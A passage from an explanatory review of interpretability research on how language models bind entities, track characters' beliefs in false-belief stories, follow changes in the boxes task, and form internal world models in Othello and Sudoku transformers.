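With 20 groups of items, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the label had become imprecise. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same weakness in the middle with a different method. Zhou's measurements suggest that this happens because the vectors for later places in a list lie closer together, which makes them easier to confuse.

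The lexical route is more precise, but the causal mask limits where it can work. The hidden state at "tea" can include "Tim", because Tim comes first, so a question about Tim can find it. But the state at "Tim" cannot include "tea", so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model needs the reflexive route, in which the later word holds a pointer to the earlier one. The two-box story also needs this route, because each box comes after its object. A reflexive pointer fails if its target isn't in the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues transplanted a pointer to "cod" into a text without cod, the model did not answer "cod". The same transplant did produce "cod" one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word itself.

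They combined the routes in a formula that scores each group $i$ as a possible source of the answer:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P,\sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i=i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three routes point to, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also gives some weight to neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ and the weights in the other two terms vary with the place in the list. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with Gemma-2-2B's probabilities, the formula scored 0.95 on average. A model that used exact position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 scored by treating every group as equally likely.

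With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical route weakened, and positional information about the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models lose facts in the middle of long inputs. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that the smaller models it examined also struggled with a task that seems to require several links at a single token position, while newer frontier models could do it.

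### Who believes what

A reader of a story also has to keep track of which characters know which facts. Psychologists test this with false-belief stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look for the marble in the basket is distinguishing Sally's belief from the marble's actual location. Passing the test is a standard sign of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want.

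In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote a set of simpler stories, called CausalToM, to find out how models do this. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question might be what Bob believes the bottle contains ("beer") or what he believes the cup contains ("unknown"). Some versions add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which changes the second answer to "coffee".

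Llama-3-70B answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly without such sentences and 92 per cent with them. Qwen2.5-14B scored 96 and 91 per cent, Llama-3.1-405B 88 and 97 per cent, and Gemma-3-27B only 53 and 39 per cent. The researchers examined the three successful models, using stories whose questions the models had answered correctly, so the results describe only how models get these questions right.

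They found one pattern again and again, which they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, sits next to some information at an earlier position. The other, the pointer, goes to the later position that will need the information. When the pointer's query matches the address's key, attention brings the information forward. Two lookbacks answer the question about Bob's bottle:

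- In the **binding lookback**, the hidden state at each drink holds the order labels of the character and the container that go with it. The question supplies the labels for Bob and the bottle. They match the ones at "beer", and what comes back is the drink's own order label, "first drink".
- In the **answer lookback**, the model uses "first drink" as a pointer and fetches the word "beer".

The most convincing test concerns the answer lookback. In the original story the answer was "coffee", the second drink. A second story had the characters and containers in the opposite order and new drinks, and its answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the last hidden state from the second story into the model's run on the original. When they copied it beyond layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the hidden state contained the word. When they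 copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both questions. At those layers the hidden state must have carried something like "first drink" and not yet a particular drink.

To test the binding lookback, they made a copy of the story with its two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the hidden state at each drink with the one for the same drink in the reversed copy. This changes the drink's order labels but not the word. The model's answer switched to the other drink, most reliably when they did this in layers 33 to 38. They could trace the labels of the characters and containers to their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.

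When a sentence describes who can see whom, the model uses a third step, the **visibility lookback**. The researchers took hidden states from a story in which one character can observe the other and put them into a story in which this character can't. Replacing the hidden states only at the sentence about observing changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, up to about layer 23. Replacing them only at the question and the last tokens had the same effect after layer 31. Between these layers, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did, as one would expect if a pointer in the question had to match an address in the sentence. It is less certain what information this lookback retrieves, but it may be the order label of the character being watched.

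### A false belief, step by step

No character in the CausalToM stories has a false belief. Each character fills one container, and anyone who didn't see it being filled has no belief about its contents. For a character to have a false belief, the contents must change without the character seeing it. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla later replaces the beer with coffee where Bob can't see her, and the model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. If the model uses the same three lookbacks, it would answer as follows.

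1. **Visibility.** The question looks back to the sentence about observing. Because Bob can't see what Carla does, nothing about Carla's action becomes part of Bob's beliefs.
2. **Binding.** The state at "beer" carries the labels for the first character and the bottle, and the state at "coffee" carries those for the second character and the bottle. The question asks for the first character and the bottle, which match "beer", so the result is "first drink".
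3. **Answer.** "First drink" leads to the word "beer".

If Bob could see Carla, the first step would bring in information about Carla, and the answer should be "coffee". The model would then need some way to select the later drink over the earlier one, which the three lookbacks don't explain.

Prakash and colleagues did find signs of these steps in Llama-3-70B on BigToM, an existing set of stories with true and false beliefs. The order labels and lookbacks appeared in similar layers but in different directions in the hidden states. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the same experiments. The visibility step may also be fragile, since none of the three models reliably answered questions that depended on who could see whom when the stories had three characters instead of two.

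### Outdated photographs and copied variables

A mechanism that handles beliefs may also handle other things. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three kinds of problem in Qwen2.5-14B. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner moves it after she drives away. In the second, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In the third, a Python variable either keeps an old copy of a list or reflects changes to the original. In each problem, a representation (Alice's belief, the photograph or the variable) may be out of date.

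Largely the same attention heads mattered for beliefs, photographs and variables. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or variable had become outdated. Heads in later layers then fetched the old or the current value. The researchers calculated how the outputs of 22 heads in the first group differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added this difference while the model was answering questions about beliefs. It pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more than the difference calculated from belief stories did. The difference calculated from code had about three quarters of that effect. The transfer was weaker in the opposite direction. The difference calculated from belief stories had 68 per cent of the full effect on photographs and 36 per cent on code.

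Brain imaging in people has linked thinking about false beliefs to a region that responds less to outdated photographs and maps, which many researchers take as evidence of machinery specialised for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in Qwen, though they don't rule it out. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in the Pythia and OLMo models, which develop during training alongside the ability to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Both findings can be right, because a head that a model needs for questions about beliefs may also help with questions about photographs.

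### Small changes to familiar stories

Models' performance on false-belief tests has improved quickly. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories, so that models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories could make an earlier model fail. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character who reads the label mistakenly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted a belief in chocolate. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen changed such stories a little at a time and concluded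 that models often fail to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

Newer models pass most of these tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four got full marks on the basic Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake when asked what one character believes about another's belief. The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case the originals were in the training data. Claude answered ten of the fourteen questions perfectly when it reasoned first, but earned only 7 of the 10 points on the same questions when it didn't.

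On the other four questions, GPT-5 got half marks on two, and every other score was zero. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it on coming home. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude listed who had put the flower where and who had been away, called the story "a classic false belief task", and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Claude's remark also suggests that it recognised a familiar type of story and stopped checking whether this one fitted. It is hard to choose between these explanations with so few stories, and models released since may do better.

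Recognition also affects GPT-5's predictions about people. In a study from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 predicted that 80 to 85 per cent of people would choose the original container in a false-belief story with four containers, but the actual figure was 59 to 71 per cent. About half of its reasoning traces referred to published findings, which mostly come from simpler stories with two containers.

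Models do far worse on stories written to be difficult. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a program searched for combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving things that would confuse models. GPT-4o was right 9 per cent of the time on these stories, and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Sahin and colleagues also note that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the standard tests, so a failure does not by itself prove that a model lacks the ability.

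### Understanding, or a substitute for it

There is a good case for calling the order label a substitute, because it records where something comes in the text, not a fact about the situation. If a writer reverses the order of "The peach is in Box 1" and "The watch is in Box 2", the labels change, but a situation model would not, because the boxes still hold the same things. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found process Alice's belief much like an old copy of a Python list. CausalToM also makes the task easier than it looks. Its instructions state that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, and its stories specify who can observe whom, so a model can succeed by tracking who did or observed what.

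But any reader needs some way to keep track of which thing is which, and people use order too. They speak of "the former" and "the latter", and Zhou cites research showing that they most easily recall the first person mentioned in a sentence. We don't usually take this as a sign that they haven't understood the sentence. Keeping the label separate from the content also lets a model answer questions about combinations that are new to it.

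Lookups of this kind are therefore best seen as one part of comprehension, which a model can have without the rest. When Claude made its mistake about the flower, its summary correctly linked the right people, places and events, so there is no sign that binding failed. But Claude missed that Adu would see a flower lying in the open. CausalToM cannot test for this kind of inference because its stories state who can see what.

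## Following changes in a story

Order labels explain how a model can link a peach to a box, but not what it does when somebody takes the peach out. Most stories consist of such changes, and the text often doesn't state their results. If a chest contains only a key and someone picks up the key, the reader has to work out that the chest is now empty. Linguists use the term entity tracking for following the current state of each thing in a text. It is a good test of comprehension because the old description stays in the text after the situation changes, so a model that only matches wording should tend to give outdated answers.

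### How people follow a story

Until the early 1980s, many psychologists assumed that readers build and remember a representation of the text itself. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reviews the evidence that readers also represent the situation the text describes. In a 1972 experiment by John Bransford and colleagues, some people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Others heard that the turtles rested beside the log. A later memory test replaced "them" with "it", so that the fish swam beneath the log. People in the first group often believed they had heard this version, while people in the second group rarely did. The wording changed in the same way for both groups, but the situation stayed the same only for the first, because a fish that swims beneath turtles on a log also swims beneath the log.

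Another experiment, from 1987, shows that the situation in a story affects what readers have in mind. People read that John either put on or took off his sweatshirt before going jogging. Two sentences later, they recognised the word "sweatshirt" faster if John was wearing it, although the word was equally far back in both texts.

Zwaan and Radvansky suggest that a reader builds a small model of the current clause and connects it to the relevant parts of a larger model of the story so far. The connections concern time, place, causes, goals and characters. The reader holds only cues for retrieving parts of the larger model in immediate memory.

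Readers don't always do all of this. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers keep track of where things are unless someone asks them to. Christianson and colleagues (2001) gave people sentences such as one beginning "While Anna dressed the baby spit up". Grammatically, this means that Anna dressed herself, but readers often confidently concluded that she had dressed the baby. Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues argued in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002) that people often process language only partially, and Ferreira and Patson (2007) compared this to the quick rules of thumb people use to make decisions. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), people read short texts twice and tried to spot changed words. The results suggest that readers take in more of a word's meaning when the sentence draws attention to it.

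Researchers dispute the explanation of the Anna sentence. Slattery and colleagues (2013) found that readers do build the correct structure but do not fully discard their first interpretation. Either way, the standard for language models should not be a reader who never makes mistakes.

### Beakers that mostly stay the same

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for something like a situation model in BART and T5, which are transformers but not GPT models. Each has an encoder that processes the whole text before another part of the network generates any output. The encoder has no causal mask, so a vector at the start of the text can reflect what happens at the end, which is impossible in a GPT model.

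The texts describe seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from only the encoder's vectors for the words that first described it. The probe was correct for 75.0 per cent of beakers with BART and 75.5 per cent with T5, compared with 64.9 per cent for a network with random parameters. Vectors from the descriptions of other beakers were almost useless, so the encoders stored information about each beaker in the vectors for its own description.

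Li and colleagues also tested whether changing the vectors changed what the model wrote. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one of which ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. In the vectors for the first text, they replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text. The mixed vectors should represent two empty beakers, although no real text had produced that combination. When T5 used them, 75.4 per cent of the instructions it wrote made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent when it used the unmixed vectors from the two texts. Li and colleagues concluded that training on text alone can produce simple representations of meaning, although the probe got all seven beakers right at once in at most 14.3 per cent of cases.

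Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, then broke down the probe's score by type of case. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7 per cent of the beakers still held what they had started with. Another 24.9 per cent had become empty, which can be predicted from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what came before. The probe was right in 86.8 per cent of these easy cases. In the remaining 12.4 per cent, where it had to combine the opening description with later changes, it was right only 3.1 per cent of the time.

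This removes most of the support for the claim that BART and T5 kept track of the beakers. The vector swap still shows that the models used what was in those vectors. But each text in that experiment described emptying only one beaker, so the result doesn't show that the vectors could hold the outcome of several changes in a row.

### Boxes and program code

Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task, the basis for the story of the peach and the watch, to rule out these shortcuts. After up to twelve operations, the model must name exactly the objects in one of the seven boxes. The researchers reported results by the number of operations that affected that box, and compared them with a strong baseline that picks at random from the objects mentioned together with the box.

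GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the opening description, and so did Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Only the GPT-3.5 models beat the baseline. After seven changes to a box, one of them, text-davinci-003, still named its contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. It did almost as well when the examples in its prompt said "containers" and "pick up" where the test said "boxes" and "move". It had more difficulty with operations such as "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which require knowing what is in Box 1. After several of these, its accuracy was close to the baseline.

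OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on a large amount of program code. It had also trained some of them on human feedback, but a model without that training could track the boxes too, so Kim and Schuster suspected that the ability came from the code. To predict code, a model may have to learn to track the current value of each variable.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* compared open-weight models before and after further training on code to test whether it helps them track changes described in a text. Tracking improved in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but the gains were small in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in Gemma. Extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit.

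The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of code, because the second model in each pair also had more training, up to 2 trillion additional tokens for DeepSeek. No model received the same amount of additional ordinary text, and some of the mathematics data sets were very small by comparison. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) cites another study, from 2023, that found better state tracking when code made up as much as half of the training data. Code probably helps with the boxes task, but these results don't show whether a model needs it to follow an ordinary story.

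### Putting the answer together when asked

None of these scores show how a model arrives at its answer. A model could update a representation of all the boxes after every sentence, as a human reader with a situation model would. It could also wait until it learns which box the question is about, then work out the answer from the sentences. Tang and colleagues tested these possibilities in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

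The results from the probes at CodeLlama-13B's final "the" point to the second possibility. These probes were nearly 90 per cent accurate for the box in question but mostly failed to locate objects among all seven boxes. A third set of probes detected very reliably whether the text had mentioned an object at all, so the vector did contain information about the other objects, but it wasn't organised by box. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model were similar.

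Tang and colleagues found no evidence that either model works through the changes one at a time after reading the question. If a model did, the earlier contents of the box should be easiest to read in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones, but neither model showed this sequence. Both seem to use attention to gather the relevant sentences in parallel, including what was originally in the box and what someone added later.

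For added objects, the process resembles the lookbacks that models use for unchanging facts. However, CodeLlama-13B wasn't good at combining the results. After a single "Put", the first object it named was correct 91 per cent of the time, but its complete answer was correct only about 19 per cent. It usually listed only the original objects or only the added ones.

### The remove tag

Taking an object out is harder to explain, because the model has to avoid a word that the text links to the box. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks the object as removed. They trained probes to distinguish whether each object had never been in a given box, was in it now, or had been removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could decode this from the vectors at both "jar" and "2".

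When the researchers then erased the information at "jar", the model again listed the jar among the box's contents. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect. The model therefore uses the mark at the object, which the researchers call a remove tag. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "jar" can't contain the box number, which comes later in the text, so the tag records that the jar was removed but not from which box.

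A further measurement supports this reading. An instruction to remove an object from one box also made that object a less likely answer, relative to other objects, when the question was about a different box. The original boxes task could not have exposed this problem because it has only one of each object, so if someone takes the jar out of Box 2, there is no jar in any other box either.

Tang and colleagues predicted that models would fail in three situations where it does matter which box an instruction refers to, or when. They wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

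| What happens in the text | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. An instruction removes the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each have a pill. An instruction removes the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 still has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1. Another puts the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% |

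The first case is the least convincing, because a person might assume that the writer meant Box 3. The second can't be explained that way, and even the larger model failed in more than a quarter of the texts.

When the researchers erased the tag in texts where CodeLlama-13B had failed, the model named the missing object again in 66 per cent of cases of the first kind and 73 per cent of the second. This is strong evidence that the tag caused many of the errors. Erasing the tag helped in only 24 per cent of cases of the third kind, where the model must also recognise that the peach went into Box 0 after it came out of Box 1. Tang and colleagues think the model handles the order of operations badly. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake. It would have if it relied only on a tag that cancels an object permanently, so it must have some way of taking the later sentence into account.

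The tag seems to occur even in models that weren't trained heavily on code. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which Tang and colleagues list as having no such training, also gave removed objects a lower probability regardless of the box.

### What the probes could miss

The probes at the last position would miss a running record spread over the text. If a model updated its record of Box 1 whenever an instruction changed that box, the latest version might be stored at the most recent "1" and stay in the key-value cache until the model needed it to answer a question. In Zwaan and Radvansky's account, human readers don't keep the whole story in immediate memory either.

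Tang and colleagues looked for records of this kind by training probes on the vector at the box number in each sentence. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes detected only 29 per cent of the objects that were in the box at that point, and only 13 per cent of the objects they identified as being in the box were there. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51 and 15 per cent. The probes at the final "the" in CodeLlama-13B did much better, at 63 and 57 per cent. Even so, these figures make the accuracy of nearly 90 per cent less impressive, because most of the objects mentioned in a text are not in the box in question, and a probe can be right most of the time by answering "no".

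The probes could still have missed a record that is stored nonlinearly or spread across many positions. If such a record exists, the remove tag suggests that the models don't use it reliably, since a correct record for Box 3 would still include the pill after someone emptied Box 0.

The prompts are a more serious limitation. The probing experiments gave the models only the text, with no instructions or examples. With this kind of prompt, Llama-3.1-70B named the full contents of a box correctly between 26 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the number of changes. With two solved examples in the prompt, it was right 91 per cent of the time after one change and 57 per cent after seven. CodeLlama-13B did badly with either prompt. Tang and colleagues found signs that examples can alter the mechanism, at least in CodeLlama-13B. Their results are therefore good evidence about how these two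 models handle text alone, but Llama-3.1-70B may work differently when given examples.

### Models against human readers

Drożdż and Heilbron reach a much more favourable conclusion about models in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (August 2026). They object that the boxes task is closer to running a program than to reading, and that nobody had given people and models the same test. They use short, more natural stories. In one, Lila is tidying up and puts a bookmark in a bag, then moves it to the drawer and looks out of the window.

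The harder stories have up to four objects and four places. Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 native English speakers and gave them 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In one version of the task, people wrote where the object was. In the other, they chose between two continuations, only one of which had the character pick up the object from the right place. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50 per cent on a version, leaving 41 participants for the first and 43 for the second.

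People were right 75.3 per cent of the time when they wrote the answer and 79.3 per cent when they chose between continuations. For written answers, accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent on the simplest stories to 65.0 per cent on the most complex ones they read, but how recently the text had mentioned the object made no clear difference. Readers seem to be limited by how much of a situation they can keep in mind, as one would expect if people build situation models with limited capacity.

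Drożdż and Heilbron tested the models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two continuations. The accuracy of Pythia, a family of open models, rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million. Like people, small models did worse on more complex stories. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion were close to perfect at every level of complexity in both versions of the task.

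A model might answer correctly only because it learned in training that bookmarks are often in drawers. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with things that nobody could put in a drawer, such as a volcano or justice. The models assigned much lower probabilities to these stories, but their accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. They were therefore following the events in the story, not relying on which objects and places usually go together.

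### How both results can be true

To say where the bookmark is, a model has to find only one place, whereas to say what Box 1 contains, it has to include every object that was put in and leave out every object that was later removed. The two studies also score answers differently. The human-level result at 410 million parameters comes from a choice between two continuations, where guessing is right half the time, while an answer in the boxes task counts only if the whole set is correct. Having to state the answer makes a large difference even within Drożdż and Heilbron's study. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained to follow instructions chose the right continuation 78.0 per cent of the time but named the right place only 55.3 per cent of the time.

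Drożdż and Heilbron's example stories also allow a shortcut, even when they use invented words. The correct answer is always the last place named in the last sentence that mentions the object. In Lila's story, that sentence ends with "to the drawer". Following this rule takes more than word association, because the model has to find the right sentence and tell where the object went from where it came from. But it takes less than a situation model, because the model doesn't have to track the other objects or combine one change with another.

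A remove tag like the one in CodeLlama-13B would not cause errors in these stories, because each object exists only once and any object that leaves one place arrives in another. Near-perfect scores are therefore compatible with the mechanism Tang and colleagues describe. A system that goes back to the text for each question can easily be more accurate than a reader who builds an account of the whole situation but forgets part of it. People had to answer within seconds after reading, whereas a model can attend to every word of the story while it answers.

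Drożdż and Heilbron are right that entity tracking is more common than earlier work suggested and doesn't require a large model specialised in code. Their results can't show whether a model could learn it without training on any code, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 include some. They also don't claim that the models understand stories as well as people do. They compared how often people and models were wrong, not whether both made the same mistakes, and they cite research in which much larger models did worse than people at spotting plot holes.

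### Why some changes need many steps

Going back to the text works well when each sentence names the object it affects. It is much harder when the effect of a sentence depends on everything that has happened so far:

> The coin is under Cup 1. Swap Cups 1 and 2. Swap Cups 2 and 3. Swap Cups 1 and 3. The coin is under Cup

After the first swap the coin is under Cup 2, after the second it is under Cup 3, and after the third it is under Cup 1 again. No sentence about a swap mentions the coin, so the model can't find the answer by looking for the last sentence that does. If $s_t$ is the position of the coin after swap $t$ and $f_t$ is the effect of that swap, then

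$$s_t=f_t(s_{t-1}).$$

A GPT model has the same number of layers however long the text is, and this limits how many such steps it can take one after another. At each layer, a position can use only what earlier positions had computed by the end of the previous layer. If one layer is enough to work out the effect of one swap, the result of the first swap is available after one layer and the result of the second after two. A model with 36 layers, like gpt-oss-120b, could then follow at most 36 swaps.

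There is a faster method, which combines the swaps before applying them to the coin:

$$f_4(f_3(f_2(f_1(s_0))))=\big((f_4\circ f_3)\circ(f_2\circ f_1)\big)(s_0).$$

The two inner pairs don't depend on each other, so the model can work out both in the same layer and combine the results in the next. Four swaps then take two layers instead of four, and 1,000 swaps take ten. Drożdż and Heilbron cite a 2025 study that found such parallel methods in transformers trained specifically to track rearrangements. A model that has learned one of these methods can track many more swaps, but still only up to a limit. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* similarly argues that transformers can become very good at tracking entities, but that this ability involves a trade-off.

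Tang and colleagues suspect that their models showed no step-by-step updating because the boxes task always names the object that moves. Ordinary text often does too, so training on it may do little to make a model learn anything more demanding. This would also fit GPT-3.5's difficulty with "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which doesn't name the objects.

### Writing the steps down

In a chain of thought, the model writes "Cup 2" after the first swap, "Cup 3" after the second and "Cup 1" after the third. Each written answer becomes part of the text, and the model processes it from the first layer. The model needs only its last answer and one new sentence to handle the next swap. The number of steps it can take then depends on how much it writes instead of how many layers it has. Tang and colleagues cite several theoretical studies that reach this conclusion.

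Based on their probes, the researchers suggest that writing down the contents of the boxes every few sentences has a second benefit, because the model then has to rely on its internal signals only over short distances. CodeLlama-13B has a signal at the box number that records which box an object left, which would be the right information to use. But this signal weakens as operations accumulate, while the cruder tag at the object stays about equally strong. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

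Even writing out the final state may help. When the prompt had two solved examples, CodeLlama-13B did better if it listed the contents of all seven boxes than if it gave the contents of only one. After two changes to a box, the model's accuracy was 37.6 per cent with the full list and 12.3 per cent without it. Kim and Schuster found that GPT models also did better with full lists. This may be because an object already listed under one box is easier to rule out for the others.

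A written list is also a situation model that anyone can inspect, although it is in the text rather than in a single hidden state. Needing a list does not mean that a model has failed to understand. Drożdż and Heilbron expect people would need extra time or pen and paper to solve the boxes task. Kim and Schuster had no trouble with it, but they had the description in front of them.

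## Recovering the state behind a sequence of moves: games, maps and orbits

Researchers know exactly what each box holds in the boxes task because they wrote the stories. For most text, nobody can write down the complete situation behind the words, so researchers have nothing exact to compare a model's hidden states with. Some therefore train small models from scratch on the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi ride. A short program can compute the state of the board or the taxi's position after every token, while the model receives only the moves. Because the researchers also control the training data, they can check that a model hasn't memorised the test sequences.

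### What counts as a world model

People use the term "world model" loosely, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. A network contains a world model if a simple function can turn its hidden states into a simplified picture of whatever produced its input:

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi(w).$$

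For a board game, $w$ is the game in progress, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves, $f_1$ is the part of the network that turns the moves into hidden states, and $g$ is a probe, usually linear. The position on the board is $\varphi(w)$.

The formula alone would admit many trivial cases, so the definition includes further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read the same picture directly from the input. It is *emergent* only if no simple function could read it from the output, since a network trained to draw the board would have to represent it. It is *causal* if changing the picture inside the network changes some aspect of the output in the way the picture predicts.

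This definition of a world model concerns how a network works rather than how accurate it is. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a giant table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say it has a model of the game. The definition also doesn't require a network to be able to simulate the results of different actions. Whether having a world model amounts to understanding is a separate philosophical question.

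### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change the colour of discs placed much earlier in the game, and the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

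Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square of one move, and the model received no information about the rules or the shape of the board. Its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of positions from new games, compared with 93 per cent before training. The researchers also trained a copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent on games with that opening, which were absent from its training data.

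They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent.

The researchers edited this board to test whether the model uses it. Suppose a row starts with a black disc, a white disc and an empty square. Black may play on the empty square because the move traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, this row would no longer make the move legal. The researchers left the list of moves unchanged and adjusted the hidden states at the last move until the probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

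The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 edited boards that no legal game can reach. The second result is the best evidence that the model works out its predictions from the board, because it can't have memorised the legal moves for boards that never occur.

### Mine or yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white, whereas Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty".

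Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The disc is black exactly when $m\times p=1$. A linear probe can read $m$ but cannot multiply it by $p$, so it cannot work out the disc's colour this way. Editing the model's internal board state also became much simpler. Adding a single vector in the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer reduced the errors to 0.10, about as few as with the original method.

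The model seems to use shortcuts alongside its internal representation of the board. From about halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. When few squares are empty, simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the board representation in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, which suggests the model was using it.

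The result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

A model may also divide up the board differently from a person. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. The model had to fill each 81-cell grid so that every digit appeared once in each row, column and 3-by-3 box, and it solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

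Linear probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80 per cent of the time, but probes for whether a given digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers for all 243 combinations. The model represents the information the rules depend on: if 7 is missing from a cell's row, column and box, then 7 can go in that cell. A researcher who had tried only the cell probes would have concluded that the model represented the grid imperfectly.

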